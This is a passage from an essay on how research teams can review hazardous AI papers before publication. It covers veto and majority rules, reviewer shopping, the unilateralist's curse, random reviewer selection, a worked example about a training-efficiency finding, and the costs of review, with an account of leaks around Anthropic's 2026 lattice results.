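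The calculation overstates the case against large panels. It treats a slip to one colleague as publication, and it leaves out the fact that a larger panel is less likely to block a sound paper by mistake. The 95% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how well reviewers keep secrets. Still, three to five reviewers seems about right for a hazardous paper, and finding people who are good at keeping secrets probably matters more than adding a sixth reviewer.

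In November 2026, Anthropic shared lattice results with a large circle of outside cryptographers. Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026) relays the account of Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation. After about 20 specialists met at MIT, Anthropic sent out roughly 26 results. It planned to publish on 25 November, but moved the date to the 27th because of Thanksgiving and then to the 30th. Drake blamed the rumours on inadvertent leaks, and thought that the circle was too large and should have used an encrypted app such as Signal instead of Slack.

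Rumours had built for two weeks, including false claims that someone had broken RSA (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). One cryptographer posted that he had seen a "very significant" result, but added that it did not concern RSA. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase felt it necessary to say that it knew of no immediate practical threat, according to Otto. On the morning of the release, Germany's cybersecurity agency said it was examining claims that RSA-2048 had been broken (Tangermann, 2026, *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*).

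Reviewers were one source of these rumours, and The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* also mentions vague social media posts by employees. None of these accounts describes a leak of the attack itself, but people who let slip only that a result existed caused a good deal of trouble. Drake still considered the review a net benefit.

### One objection or three

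Suppose five reviewers read a sound paper and each wrongly objects 20% of the time, independently. Under a veto rule, the paper is published only if all five approve, which happens 33% of the time (0.8^5), so the rule blocks 67% of sound papers. A majority rule blocks 6%. If each reviewer also wrongly approves a dangerous paper 20% of the time, the rules compare as follows.

| Objections needed to block | Sound papers blocked | Dangerous papers released | Best rule if releasing a dangerous paper is this many times as bad as blocking a sound one |
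|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (veto) | 67% | 0.03% | More than 3,136 |
| 2 | 26% | 0.7% | 196 to 3,136 |
| 3 (majority) | 6% | 6% | 12 to 196 |
| 4 | 0.7% | 26% | 0.8 to 12 |
| 5 (one approval is enough) | 0.03% | 67% | Less than 0.8 |

The last column assumes that 2% of papers are dangerous, or odds of 1 to 49. Reviewers object to 80% of dangerous papers and 20% of sound ones, so each objection multiplies those odds by 4 and each approval divides them by 4. After one objection and four approvals, the odds that a paper is dangerous are 1 to 3,136, but a team with a veto rule would still withhold it. A majority rule is best under the 5% limit from the previous section, which treats a harmful publication as 19 times as bad as a mistaken delay. Conjecture's "strong majority" rule would probably have let two of its four reviewers block a paper.

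These numbers hold only if the reviewers' errors are independent. If the five reviewers always made the same mistakes, every rule would block 20% of sound papers and release 20% of dangerous ones. A veto works worse when reviewers have different priors, because the most worried reviewer then decides nearly every case.

The best argument for a veto is that reviewers know different things. One may know about a criminal use that the other four have never heard of, and would be outvoted under majority rule. Instead of a veto, a team could let a single objection pause publication for two weeks. The objector would have to give reasons, and the others would have to answer them before the vote. This gives a reviewer with relevant knowledge a chance to inform the others, without letting one who is simply more worried block publication permanently.

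A panel can also agree on a joint text, as CIRG did for the lattice results. The author then gets one clear answer, but can't tell how many members had doubts. If members write down their own verdicts before drafting together, the author can have both the joint answer and the individual verdicts.

### Asking until somebody says yes

The bottom row of the table also applies to an author who asks reviewers one at a time and publishes as soon as one approves. A dangerous paper has a 20% chance of getting past one reviewer. If the author is willing to ask up to three, the chance is 49%, and with up to ten it is 89%.

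It is natural, even for an honest author, to think that a reviewer who objects has misunderstood the paper and to look for someone who knows the subject better. After an approval, the author is much less likely to look for a second opinion.

An approval is also weaker evidence of safety when it comes at the end of such a search. Approval from a single planned review divides the odds that a paper is dangerous by 4. Approval from at least one of up to five reviewers divides them by only about 1.5, because nearly every sound paper and two thirds of dangerous ones would get it. Anyone who hears that an outside expert cleared a paper should ask how many experts the author approached.

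### The unilateralist's curse

Several teams that independently hold the same result can produce this outcome without anyone shopping for approval. In the model by Bostrom and colleagues, each team makes an unbiased estimate of the value of publishing, with some random error, and publishes if its estimate is above zero. Suppose publishing is harmful, with a true value one standard deviation of that error below zero. Each team then has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it beneficial. The chance that at least one team publishes is about 50% with four teams and 58% with five.

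One of the paper's historical examples is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had kept the secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it, because they thought nuclear secrecy kept policy in the hands of a small elite. Bostrom and colleagues don't claim that publishing it was a mistake.

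A veto produces the same problem in reverse. When any one member can block an action, the most pessimistic member decides, and the group does too little. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution.

One of the three proposed remedies is for teams to share their evidence and reasoning, although with an information hazard, sharing may itself be the dangerous act. Another is for each team to discount its own estimate, as a sensible bidder in an auction does on realising that the winner is usually whoever overvalued the item most. In one version of the model, a team should publish only if its estimate is above 0.54 when two teams hold the result, and above 1 when four do.

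The remaining remedy is for a team to keep its opinion but let the group decide, which the paper sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought". A team can follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote among everyone able to publish, or imagine how the others would vote if it can't contact them. Groups can also create a new procedure. In 1974, American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until a conference at Asilomar the following February agreed on guidelines.

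People who thought a line of research too dangerous may have abandoned it before reaching the result, so a vote among those who have the result will lean towards publication. Outside reviewers can correct some of this. But reviewing one team's paper does nothing about four other teams that have the same result and don't ask anyone. If all five used the same panel, its members would know that others had found the result and held it back, though they would also know a great many secrets.

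*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong post, points out that the unilateralist's curse assumes people act naively on their own impressions. A fully rational team would take into account that its decision matters only if nobody else publishes, which is a sign that the others think publishing is a bad idea. The post calculates that if there are 15 teams whose impressions are each right 75% of the time, and wrongly publishing is as bad as wrongly withholding, a team that likes the paper should publish with a probability of only about 15%.

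Teams would do better by pooling their judgments than by each correcting for the curse alone. If each of the 15 teams made that correction but decided separately, a harmful paper would still come out 43% of the time, compared with 99% if they ignored the curse, and a good paper would stay unpublished 18% of the time. A majority vote among the same teams would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history is full of people who were right to defy the majority, such as Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. It adds that conformity, loyalty and punishment already hold dissenters back, and that a principle of conformity would hold them back further. Bostrom and colleagues had conceded much of this, but they argue that people may remember successful rebels better than failed ones, and that modern science rewards originality,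 so the old pressures may no longer offset the curse. A commenter on the essay suggests a good compromise: "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." The comments also include a warning that the people in a majority may all be following one authority.

Armstrong (2016) objects in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that institutions often manage the problem already. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and puts future AI in all three groups. Publication decisions need special care because a paper on a faster training method, unlike the drug, has no later trial to pass before people can use it.

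### When opposite biases help

Reviewers who lean in opposite directions may be able to keep each other honest. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (1999) studied two advisers who both know the right answer but want the decision-maker to do something slightly different. Everyone knows which way each adviser leans. The advisers speak in turn, and each hears what the other says.

Suppose a team must decide how long to delay a paper, and the right delay is between 0 and 12 months. One reviewer favours openness and wants a shorter delay than is right. The other is cautious and always wants one month more than is right. The reviewer who favours openness speaks first, and the team follows that advice unless the cautious reviewer asks for at least two months more.

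If the right delay is five months, the cautious reviewer would like six. If the first reviewer says five, objecting would produce at least seven, which is no closer to six, so the cautious reviewer has no reason to object. If the first reviewer says four, the cautious reviewer can ask for six and get it, so understating leads to a longer delay than telling the truth. This works whenever the right delay is less than ten months. Above that, the cautious reviewer's threat fails because the team would never believe that a paper needed more than 12.

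Two advisers who are biased in the same direction can't keep each other's claims in check this way, because the first can exaggerate and expect the second to go along. In one of Krishna and Morgan's examples, consulting only the less biased adviser gives an average squared error of 0.0083 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the best outcome in which both advisers' messages affect the decision gives 0.0247. In that case, the team would do better to ignore the more biased adviser.

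Two opposed advisers convey nothing if both are extreme, which in the delay example means that each wants a delay at least six months longer or shorter than is right. Pairing an extremist with a moderate can help, but in the paper's example only if the moderate speaks last. The published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), adds that letting opposed advisers answer each other in a longer debate can bring out the whole truth.

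Real reviewers don't know the right answer, and a team rarely knows exactly how biased its reviewers are. Krishna and Morgan call their model only a partial description because real advisers also know different things, which can justify asking a second like-minded adviser. The practical lesson is to ask opposed reviewers for their reasons, one after the other, and to let a moderate reply last.

A panel can look balanced and still be useless. Two worried and two relaxed reviewers, like those in the previous section, will split evenly on almost every paper. Whoever breaks the tie then decides alone, and the team has told four people a secret for no benefit. If any reviewer can veto publication, the worried ones will block nearly every paper. Before appointing opposed reviewers, a team could ask each of them what finding would change their mind, since the vote of someone who can't name one is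 fixed in advance and gives the team no information.

### Who picks the reviewers

Authors can find suitable reviewers fastest, but they may also know who is lenient. Suppose ten people are qualified to review a dangerous paper, and only two would approve it. An author who wants approval can put both on a panel of three and win the vote. If someone draws the three at random, both appear in only 8 of the 120 possible panels, or about 7%.

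Random assignment was also part of the reform that made Gujarat's pollution auditors more honest. In a small field, though, the person drawn may be a competitor or may not be able to follow the paper. Whoever runs the draw should first remove people with conflicts of interest, and could let the author reject one name by giving a reason in writing.

With a standing list of reviewers, a team can check whether people can keep secrets and are available before an urgent case arises. But everyone also knows whom to lobby, and reviewers change jobs. Conjecture planned to check every quarter who had access to each of its projects, and a list of reviewers needs similar regular checks.

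A third party can choose people the author would not have thought of. For joint projects, Conjecture required at least one adjudicator whom both organisations trusted. According to Basis Desk, two researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, founded CIRG to coordinate AI labs, NIST and academics, and its organisers want to make it an independent nonprofit. A body like that could choose reviewers for many labs. But it would have to know something about each paper to find the right people, so more people would have to keep the secret. A lab that disliked its choices could also look for reviewers elsewhere.

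The best arrangement for most teams is probably to have someone outside the team keep a list of reviewers, remove those with conflicts of interest, and draw from the rest at random.

None of this helps if the author can discard an unwelcome verdict and ask someone else. Before contacting anyone, the team should write down its questions and how many people it will ask. It should then record everyone it approached, including those who refused, along with each verdict and the reasons for overruling any verdict. A person outside the team should hold a copy, so that the author can reject the advice but can't hide it. The record should leave out the method, since even a list of who knows a secret is, in Conjecture's words, "a minor infosecurity hazard".

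### A worked example

In this invented example, a seven-person safety team at a nonprofit studies how concepts form inside a language model during training. It finds that presenting the training data in a certain order makes concepts form sooner and cuts the computing power needed to train small models by 20%. The team wants to publish what it learned about concepts.

The nonprofit requires review of any result that cuts training costs by more than 5%, however harmless the authors think it is. A board member who didn't work on the paper will make the decision. Before anyone contacts a reviewer, the board member writes down a 2% prior for harm and a 5% limit. The keeper of an outside list then draws the reviewers from it.

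The full method goes to an engineer who recently left a large lab, owns no shares in it and has no contact with any team that trains models. The engineer has to find out whether the saving is real and whether it holds on larger models. After a week, the engineer finds that the saving falls to 12% on a model ten times the size. If the saving had vanished, the review could have ended there and the team could have published.

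Three people from different communities judge the consequences: an economist who studies AI progress, an engineer who trains weather models and a safety researcher from another organisation. They see a summary and the first engineer's findings, but not the data order. Each separately estimates how many weeks the paper would add to capabilities and to safety, and gives a likelihood ratio for harm. The ratios are 2, 3 and 6. The economist gave the 6 because small companies without their own efficiency researchers would gain most, which the others hadn't considered. After reading each other's reasons, they revise their ratios to 3, 3 and 4.

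The board member takes the reviewers' middle ratio, 3, which raises the chance of harm from 2% to 5.8%, just over the limit. The reviewers then consider a version that describes the concepts but leaves out the data order. Their middle ratio for this version is 1.5, which gives a 3% chance of harm. The board member decides to publish that version now and reconsider the rest in six months. The safety researcher objects that a capable reader could work out the order from the finding, and the objection goes into the record.

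Only eight people know the full method. If each has a 95% chance of keeping it secret, the chance that all of them do is 66%, compared with 70% before the review. If the board member and the other three reviewers had also seen the method, the chance would have been 54%.

| Step | Failure it reduces | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic trigger | Authors who underestimate their own result | Risky results that don't cut training costs |
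| Random draw by an outsider | Shopping for a lenient reviewer | Biases that everyone on the list shares |
| Test by an engineer without ties | Exaggerated results, and use by a competitor | Out-of-date knowledge, and an engineer who can't forget the method |
| Separate estimates from three communities | Shared blind spots and conformity | Reliance on one summary, and predictions that nobody may be able to check |
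| Decision with the prior and limit set in advance | Value judgements hidden in expert verdicts, and deadlock | The board member's own values and loyalty to the nonprofit |
| Record with an outside copy | Advice that disappears | Advice that the nonprofit reads and wrongly rejects |

The middle ratio of 3 is just above 2.6, where the decision changes. The board member should treat a result this close to the limit as a reason to look harder for a safer version, as happened here, rather than as a measurement.

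### What review costs

A review like this could take a month, even if everyone replies promptly. Suppose a lab writes 50 papers a year and one is dangerous. Reviewing all of them would delay the 49 sound papers by a total of 196 weeks. If a trigger selected only five papers, including the dangerous one, the total delay to sound papers would be 16 weeks. Most of the benefit therefore depends on a good trigger, which nobody has tested.

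Authors can lose credit if a delay lets another group publish first. Hill and Stein found that structural biologists greatly overestimated this risk, but AI research moves quickly, and one lost paper can matter a lot to a doctoral student. A team can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its paper, a short code that doesn't reveal the text but can later prove the team had it on that date. This might settle a dispute over who was first, but a hiring committee probably won't give it much weight.

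The burden is heaviest for small groups. A large lab can give the work to full-time staff, while a team of seven has to ask for favours and may have a grant that ends soon. Armstrong argues that small companies have less need to worry about the curse, because regulators can more easily restrict their products afterwards. That reasoning doesn't apply to papers, because nobody can recall one after publication, whatever the size of the group that wrote it. To ease the burden, funders could pay for a shared panel and let one reviewer clear the easy cases within a week.

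A quick review could even lead to more publication. Without clear rules, a cautious researcher may hold back a harmless paper for years because nobody has the job of approving it. But the panel would need to decide in advance what happens when a reviewer misses the deadline. If silence counts as an objection under a veto rule, a reviewer who is too busy to read a paper can block it.
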